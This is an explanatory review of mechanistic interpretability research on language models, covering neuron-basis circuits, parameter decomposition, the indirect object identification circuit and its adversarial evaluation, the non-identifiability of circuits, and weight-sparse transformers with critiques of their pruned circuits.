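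In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim about size. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark on subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

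Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average activation. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit's own neurons are set to their averages instead. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, and a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores.

Much of the improvement came from a change of units like the one in the matrix example. Earlier work had treated the entries of an MLP's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before the second matrix mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that features tend to line up with these activations because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The MLP's output has no such preferred directions. RelP, a better method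 of estimating each neuron's effect, closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

The two comparisons conflict less than they appear to. Ameisen and colleagues measured how interpretable their units are and how well the units reproduce a model's computation on varied text, while this benchmark tests only the choice between two forms of a verb. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with autoencoders, not transcoders. But they obtained results similar to those from cross-layer transcoders on a question that requires finding a city's state and then the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

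These circuits are still input-dependent. RelP traces each input separately, holding the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of each neuron's activation function at the values recorded on that input. Arora and colleagues say that a circuit's neurons and the connections between them may both depend on the input. A neuron that helps with verb agreement in these sentences may do something unrelated in other text. The fixed weights between neurons are exact on every input, but finding a small circuit for one task doesn't make the full set of weights easier to interpret.

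### Parameter components

Researchers using parameter decomposition keep the original weights but look for better units within them. They split the weights into components that sum to the original weights. They try to make each component as simple as possible and to need as few components as possible on any one input. In the matrix example, a single component adds the two inputs and writes the sum to both outputs.

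Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, 2025) introduced the approach, but each of its components takes as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, 2025) needs less memory because it splits each weight matrix separately. These methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms spread over several neurons or heads. Other researchers applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a full language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

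VPD works as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder: $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$. Each subcomponent reads its input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. A separate network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent at each position in the text, as a number between 0 and 1.
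3. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask that can take any value from its importance up to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, weakened or removed. The remainder always counts as unimportant.
4. It runs the model with the masked weights and penalises any change in the output. Some masks are random, and an optimiser searches for others that do as much damage as possible.
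5. Further penalties keep the importances low, discourage subcomponents that matter at many positions, and keep the remainder small.

VPD's masks are a stricter test than the usual ablation, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to a logit and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the usual test could count both as unimportant. VPD also uses masks that remove only one of them, which changes the logit by 3, so it has to count both as important.

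### Results on a small language model

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these were important at each position. The model's loss depends on which subcomponents the researchers keep:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss |
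|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All of them, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Important ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important subcomponents on their own leave out a good deal. Adversarial masks did more damage. They changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25.3 after 160, compared with 67.2 when all the weight matrices are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "somewhat robust" to 20 steps and not at all robust to 160. They argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, but they don't claim to have found the right level.

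In a comparison of VPD with transcoders, each method was used to replace all four MLP layers. For a given number of active units, the model lost less performance with VPD under each of three ways of counting units. However, the comparison was biased towards VPD, which had been trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output. When both were trained for the same objective, VPD's general advantage disappeared, though its results depended less on the choice of objective than the transcoders' did.

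The clearest difference was in feature splitting. When VPD was trained with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as in the main decomposition, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted by a different criterion from the 10,000 above), while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. VPD's number stayed stable because of the masks. Suppose VPD split a connection of strength 2 into three copies of strength 2, each important in a different context. In any of these contexts, the masks could switch on the other two copies, which would raise the total to 6 and spoil the output.

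VPD also gives a much shorter account of attention than a table of feature pairs. In the second layer, it uses 15 subcomponents for the query matrix and 48 for the key matrix, which gives only 720 pairs for each head and each distance between tokens. The researchers calculated the strength of every pair from the weights, using data only to decide whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative. One pair is strongest in several heads when the two tokens are close together. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", even an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and a general rule for this pair has to include such mistakes. Positions also still compete in the softmax, so the strength of a pair does not by itself determine how much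 attention a token receives.

To study whole circuits, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". They first searched for the fewest subcomponents that could produce the answer with all the others removed, and found six. These form two paths, one that carries the information that the princess is female and one that detects the verb and promotes a pronoun. The six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when adversarial masks partly restored the other subcomponents. A search that included adversarial masks found 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of only 0.443 under such masks.

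The six subcomponents correspond to two important paths, but they omit most of what the model computes to reach its answer, including whatever suppresses other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the literature on circuits has this problem. Arora and colleagues' completeness test partly guards against it, but they also set all the ablated neurons to their averages at the same time, so a similar search might enlarge their 200-neuron circuits too.

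Because subcomponents are part of the weights, researchers can also test an interpretation of a subcomponent by editing it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is important after the first character of an emoticon and changed its output direction to promote "o", so that the model would predict surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A small adapter worked better and had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else. Still, the edit was based on an interpretation of the weights, and it changed the model's behaviour on emoticons in general rather than on one prompt.

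### From one input to every input

Causal importance is input-dependent, but Bushnaq and colleagues designed it so that explanations of single inputs can be combined into a global one. They illustrate the need for this with a useless decomposition, in which one invents a component for every text $x$ that reproduces the model's output on $x$ and is called important only there. Each text would then have a perfect one-component explanation, but the collection would be a lookup table. The masks rule this out because they could switch on components invented for other texts at the same time, which would ruin the output.

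If the masks work as intended, explanations of different inputs can be merged by taking the union of their components. Let $S(x)$ be the set of components important on input $x$. The model should give the right output on $x$ with any set of components that includes $S(x)$. The union of $S(x_1)$ and $S(x_2)$ includes both sets, so the same reduced model works for both inputs. The same holds for any number of inputs.

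Ordinary ablation doesn't justify merging circuits found on different inputs. In the earlier example, A adds 3 and B subtracts 3. Suppose the usual test finds that neither is needed on one input, because they cancel, and that only A is needed on another. The merged circuit contains A without B, so it is wrong by 3 on the first input. Merging task circuits or pruned graphs carries the same risk.

The merged set lists the parts but not what makes each one important on a new prompt, so it isn't yet an input-independent description. A separate neural network estimates that importance, and nobody has explained how this network works. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that their attribution graphs can't be used to compute the model's output, because the graphs summarise each interaction as a single number for one prompt. They leave most of the work on how subcomponents interact through the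 MLP's nonlinearity to future research. The merging argument is also only as reliable as the masks, which held up against about 20 steps of optimisation on ordinary text.

### Shared weights and interference

Parameter decomposition assumes that the weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues question this assumption in methods such as APD. When two features are the positive and negative halves of one dimension and share a weight of 2, no decomposition into a sum can give each feature its own component at full strength. They accept that one could treat the shared weight as a single component, but this seems less natural to them when two features share a weight only partly and need different values, as in their 128-feature toy model.

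Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such sharing in their decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. They added the penalty on frequent use partly to break up such combinations. For example, a subcomponent that is fully important at 200 positions in a batch incurs a penalty of $200 \log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$, while two that are each fully important at 100 positions incur about 1,332 in total. The penalty helps when the two jobs have separate weights that happen to add up to one simple matrix, but it can't split jobs that use the same weight.

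Splitting the weights into subcomponents doesn't remove interference either. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, one can split the compressing matrix into five subcomponents, one for each feature, and the expanding matrix into five more. The connections between the two sets are the same 25 virtual weights as before, including the 20 that have no role in the copying. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise expect superposition to produce more interactions between subcomponents than the output depends on.

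Causal importance can filter these out. When only feature 1 is active, the bias and the ReLU remove its effect on the other four outputs, so only one expanding subcomponent is important. When features 1 and 3 are both fully active, the network outputs feature 2 by mistake, and the subcomponent for feature 2 becomes the important one. A correct estimate of importance would therefore include the interference exactly when it changes the output. But VPD learns to estimate importance from text, and if features 1 and 3 never occur together in that text, training doesn't test the estimate on prompts that combine them.

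## Whether a circuit found on one dataset holds on others

Researchers have found circuits for many tasks, and one could try to build an input-independent description by collecting them, with each circuit covering the prompts of its own task. For this to work, a circuit found on one dataset would have to hold on new prompts for the same task. Each circuit would also have to contain something specific to its task, or the collection would list the same parts repeatedly. The best-studied example is indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to".

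### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model scored the right name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time.

The task has a simple solution: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. They sort the heads into seven classes, which do the following on the Mary and John prompt ("S" stands for the subject, John):

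| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, read this signal and steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
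| Name mover heads | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when a researcher disables the name mover heads |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces only what one head sends directly to a chosen later component with what that head sends on a prompt with three unrelated names. Patching the paths from three late heads to the output sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. On average, the name mover heads put 0.59 of their attention on that name.

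To check that these heads copy names, the researchers took the vector at a name's position from early in the model and passed it through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. This result is nearly input-independent, because it depends on the head's fixed weights and the name, not on where the head attends in a particular prompt.

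The evidence for the circuit as a whole is narrower. To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average over prompts that used the same template but three different names. The average still carries information about the sentence's grammar, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. They also left the MLPs in place without explaining them. The model still did the task well when they disabled any one MLP after the first, but it failed when they disabled all of those MLPs together. The circuit also failed the hardest of their tests.

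### Failures on ordinary prompts

A circuit that matches the model on average can still fail on some prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases. They kept the circuit's connections intact and replaced the value on every other connection with its value on a second prompt. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, which is 0 if the two give identical probabilities. Combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts gave a million pairs.

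For one prompt, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model's top answer was "Tiffany". When the replacement prompt was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden, the circuit's top answer was "them".

The circuit should tolerate this replacement, because the explanation by Wang and colleagues doesn't depend on the place or the object. The test may still seem too harsh, since it feeds information about a garden and a drink into a sentence about a house and a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated it with replacement prompts that matched the original more closely, as in earlier evaluations. They applied both versions to two other published circuits. One completes year ranges such as "from the year 1694 to 16" in GPT-2 small, and the other predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function, in a four-layer model without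 MLPs.

| Circuit | Replacement prompts | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Year range | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Year range | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Python parameters | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python parameters | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

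With matched replacements, the indirect object circuit is fairly close to the model on a typical prompt, but it still makes confident mistakes. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob are having fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, while the circuit predicts "Jacob" and makes it almost 700 times as likely as its next choice.

The objects "kiss" and "necklace" appear in seven of the ten worst matched pairs, although the dataset has eight equally likely objects. The researchers suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but they haven't identified these parts. They found no pattern they could explain in the other failures. The circuit for year ranges was more reliable. Its top answer matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs with unrestricted replacements.

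According to the same study, about 31,000 random prompts are enough for such a test to find, with 99.9% confidence, an upper limit on the circuit's error that holds for 99.9% of the task's prompts. The limit does not cover the remaining 0.1% and applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample, so a random sample of this kind cannot establish a claim about every input.

Researchers can also try to repair a circuit that fails. A case study in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) keeps a reference circuit for indirect object identification intact and searches 3,574 possible additions to it, each a head at one kind of position. The search then deletes additions as long as the circuit still agrees well enough with the full model. Such a repair is fitted to the prompts used in the search, so it needs testing on other prompts.

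### Different circuits with the same function

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Suppose components A and B each add 3 to a score, and the model answers "yes" if the total is above 2. Either component is enough on its own, so a method that tests A for removal first will discard A and keep B, while one that tests B first will discard B and keep A. Both resulting circuits reproduce the answer, though they share no components.

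This problem is called non-identifiability, because the tests cannot identify one explanation as the right one. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) measured it in small MLPs trained on Boolean functions by enumerating the candidate explanations. They found multiple circuits that reproduced a network without error, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

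The circuit found also depends on the method used. A popular method called EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching each component, for all components at once, using gradients at several points between an original prompt and an altered one. A 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues found that these estimates vary greatly from input to input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with another method, RelP, on the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, measured as the number of components they share divided by the number in either circuit. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

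*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also work differently. It uses a copying task in which the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target. The paper divides words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, and adds a control condition that samples words according to their frequency. The same rule solves the task in every band.

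They extracted circuits with ACDC, a method that goes through a model's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output. Five models, five conditions and three random samples of prompts gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also consistently larger. A researcher who compared only the lists of connections might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

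To test that conclusion, the researchers took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one band. In Pythia-1.4b, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. The second gain is 97% of the first, a ratio called the transfer efficiency. It would be far lower if the added connections performed a computation that only their own band needs.

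As a check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt means "copy a word from the prompt", and another means "answer from a memorised table". Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the researchers ran the same analysis on these six.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
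|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Two-rule models | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when they exist. In the Pythia models, it found differences in structure but almost no matching difference in function. The researchers also replaced the model's internal state on a prompt from one band with its state on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave transfer efficiencies between 94% and 99%.

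Despite these results, individual circuits may still be unreliable on new data. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. So a circuit can be part of the right mechanism but lack connections needed for other inputs.

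They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides such gaps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the discovery method rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, doing so raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points.

### Two mechanisms in one circuit

The opposite error is also possible, because a single circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced such a case in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box. They then used EAP-IG to find one circuit for the mixture in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that a circuit preserves, can be negative here.

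| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixture of the two tasks does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. A circuit's high faithfulness on a dataset is therefore no evidence that the model processes all the prompts in that dataset the same way.

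Rai and colleagues then asked whether ordinary task datasets contain such mixtures. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or kind of words while keeping the task the same. For example, some prompts for indirect object identification had three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others, using three models and 136 pairs of variants. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

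Some of the losses were large. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, a circuit found on prompts asking about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth. A result is harder to interpret when one variant's circuit works on the other variant but not the reverse. The first variant may use all the components the second uses and more, or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap.

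Rai and colleagues propose a method that scores every connection on each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, then finds one circuit for each group. In all seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, the method put the two variants into mostly separate groups. In four of these pairs, the new circuits clearly specialised in different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method mainly finds the clearest differences between variants.

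### Components that every task needs

A collection of circuits would also be of little use if the circuits for different tasks were nearly the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models. It defines a task's circuit as the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's prompts. The researchers disabled each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and on the others.

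| Components | Method | Share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers (median) | Extra loss from disabling a task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt, but mostly because they contain parts that every task needs. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuits for six tasks share 14 whole MLP layers and three heads, one of which attends mainly to the start of the text. Addition was a partial exception, since disabling the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

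Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur. This could happen even if the model follows the same steps on every prompt. For example, the same heads might move "Mary" and "Tiffany" to the last position while different neurons process the two names. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

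The recurrence figures are also high partly because a component only has to appear on half of the prompts to be included in the task circuit. If it must appear on every prompt, the task circuits of heads and MLP layers cover only 38.5% of each prompt's circuit on average. An input-independent description would need to account for the rest.

### One mechanism or many

Circuits for the same task may differ because a noisy method returns different versions of one mechanism, or because the model has several mechanisms that a task circuit averages together. Overlap between circuits isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45. Circuits for different frequency bands in Pythia-1.4b had a lower overlap, 0.37, but still largely worked on one another's bands. The two studies used different models, tasks and methods, so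 the numbers are only roughly comparable.

Testing a circuit on other prompts is more informative. The results support a single mechanism when only word frequency changes, and several mechanisms when the answer's position or the prompt's structure changes. A single mechanism was more likely in the copying task because the rule is the same for every word.

Noise might still explain some of the 86 one-way failures. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise by resampling their test prompts, which leaves out the variation from repeating the circuit search on new prompts. But noise is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.93 to 0.27. In the Pythia models, circuits from repeated searches performed almost identically on one another's prompts, even in Pythia-1.4b, where only 21–27% of the connections turned up in all three searches. Circuit size can't explain the drop either, because all the circuits in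 that comparison contain 5% of the model's connections.

The failures on romantic objects would also be evidence for several mechanisms if someone found the components responsible. Sun (2025), as cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that the stability of a model's circuits across inputs predicts how well the model generalises. This would be surprising if instability came only from the search method. But Sun did not test whether circuits that differed in structure also differed in function.

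If the problem is noise, researchers can repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most runs. Doing this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the Pythia models. If the model has several mechanisms, a collection of circuits needs one for each mechanism and a rule that predicts which mechanism the model will use on a new prompt. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to their groups.

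## Training models with few connections so that the weights can be read

The methods above all start from models that were not trained to be readable. The alternative is to train a model to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a concept over many entries. According to the note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the big advantage is certainty that the interactions are sparse and include no interference weights, provided one treats the neurons and the residual stream entries as the features.

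### How the training and pruning work

Gao and colleagues' models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, or channels. After every training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Training still updates every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if an update makes it large enough. One part of the model, a table of which token tends to follow which, stays dense. It is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

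To measure how readable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. They extract a circuit for each task as follows:

1. They treat each neuron, each entry of a head's query, key or value vector, and each read or write of a residual channel as a node. Every nonzero weight is an edge between two nodes.
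2. They give each node a mask that is on or off for all prompts and all positions. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the pretraining data.
3. They use gradient descent to look for masks that solve the task with few nodes.
4. They keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 on the right token.

Compared with a dense model that predicts code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

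### A circuit with nine connections

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. The tokenizer treats an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, either `("` or `('`, and the model has to produce the matching close.

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on both opening tokens, so it detects quotes. A second neuron is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type.
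2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last position is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the type.
3. The copied value is positive or negative depending on the type, and it raises the score of the matching closing token.

The circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges. To check the claim about the query, Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant across the whole pretraining distribution. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when the query was set to zero. The constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what the query does.

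Across the tasks, fixing every node outside a circuit at its average value preserves performance, while fixing only the circuit's nodes severely damages performance. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, provides stronger evidence. One head detects opening brackets and averages over all the preceding tokens, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. If the threshold were 0.15, one opening bracket in 10 tokens would give 0.1, and the model would treat the list as flat. Two would give 0.2, and it would treat the list as nested. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens would give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model makes this mistake. It also closes a flat list with two brackets if an earlier code comment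 contains unmatched opening brackets. The researchers predicted both failures from the circuit, on inputs unlike those they had used to find it.

The researchers examined only three circuits this closely, spent about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. Some nodes also carry information in how active they are. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three levels of activity, depending on whether the position is outside a list, inside a list or inside a nested list.

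### Capability and cost

Making a model sparser at a fixed size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. Gao and colleagues report that it is still difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this comes from the hardware, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. The researchers argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not make them as efficient as dense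 ones, because it would need extra space for wiring to bring each weight to the right place. The researchers' training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive, which better methods might fix.

For these reasons they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. The paper's first author, leogao (2025), writes in a forum post that the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which could help develop a general theory of cognition.

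### Small circuits that don't match the model

The 16-fold difference in size is useful only if the pruned circuits compute what the model computes. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple children's stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable, but the paper found four signs that they were unfaithful to the model.

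Pruning could find a circuit even for a nonsensical task. The prompts were sentences such as "when rita went to the woods,", and the "correct" next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of these right. The real task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few for a task the model had no reason to learn.

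Pruning could also remove a step that the model relies on. On the real pronoun task, the original model has a head that attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains no query or key nodes, so its head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its only remaining value nodes are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. The full model has other value nodes, so it needs the attention pattern to pick out the name.

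Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. For example, one node separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

The last test used new prompts. Drori had pruned the model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it mostly follows the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed only the second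 rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences.

Layer normalisation explains part of the problem. Suppose the residual stream has a size of 10 before the final normalisation and the circuit contributes 1 in the right direction. Normalisation scales that contribution to 0.1. If pruning shrinks the stream to a size of 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5, so a few nodes can produce an answer that originally took many. When Drori held the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scales improved the circuits' behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

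These results are evidence against the pruning method, but Drori says they have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. They also don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero rather than to their averages, which gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, though choosing between "he" and "she" would then have taken about 100 nodes. One commenter found the evidence that the nodes' behaviour changed convincing, but was surprised that setting nodes to zero gave smaller circuits, having generally seen the opposite.

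Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that averages are an imperfect test. Under a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, researchers should be able to replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on real data, and swap any two values that supposedly mean the same thing, without hurting performance. Their circuits don't fully meet this standard. The criticism applies less to the bracket circuit than to most, because predictions based on that circuit held in the unpruned model. It applies more to the 16-fold figure, because that figure depends on automatic pruning of both the sparse and the dense model.

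Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, reported similar problems and suggested using that field's adversarial masks, which switch discarded parts back on. The optimiser should choose one mask for a whole batch of text, because otherwise it could exploit noise to break even a correct circuit. Such masks greatly enlarged the circuit for "The princess lost". Drori considers it an open question whether sparse models would still have the smaller circuits if pruning had to be faithful.

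### Whether the circuits are global

leogao describes the OpenAI circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". This is true in that one circuit serves every prompt in a task, unlike an attribution graph. But the researchers chose the nodes using a task dataset, so these are task circuits and still input-dependent.

They do come closer to an input-independent description than most task circuits, because one can count what they leave out. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quote circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. Someone who wanted to know what these four components do on any text would have to explain only 32 more. The other two circuits are harder:

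| Circuit | Edges of its components to the rest of the model | Prospect of tracing it without task data, according to Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 41 | Optimistic |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | May be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | Likely difficult |

The researchers also found that only some of the nodes in the quote circuit mean the same thing across all the pretraining text. A reader who labelled every node by its role in one task would therefore mislabel some of them for other text.

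### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. To find the text on which a single nonzero MLP weight matters, they set it to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change most. They show these passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages have in common. For example, one function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

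They score each function by restoring the weight only in certain places. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, the function recovers 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the function is false leaves an increase of 0.0008, those places recover 20%. The score is the smaller of the first number and one minus the second:

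$$score = \min(0.9,\; 1 - 0.2) = 0.8$$

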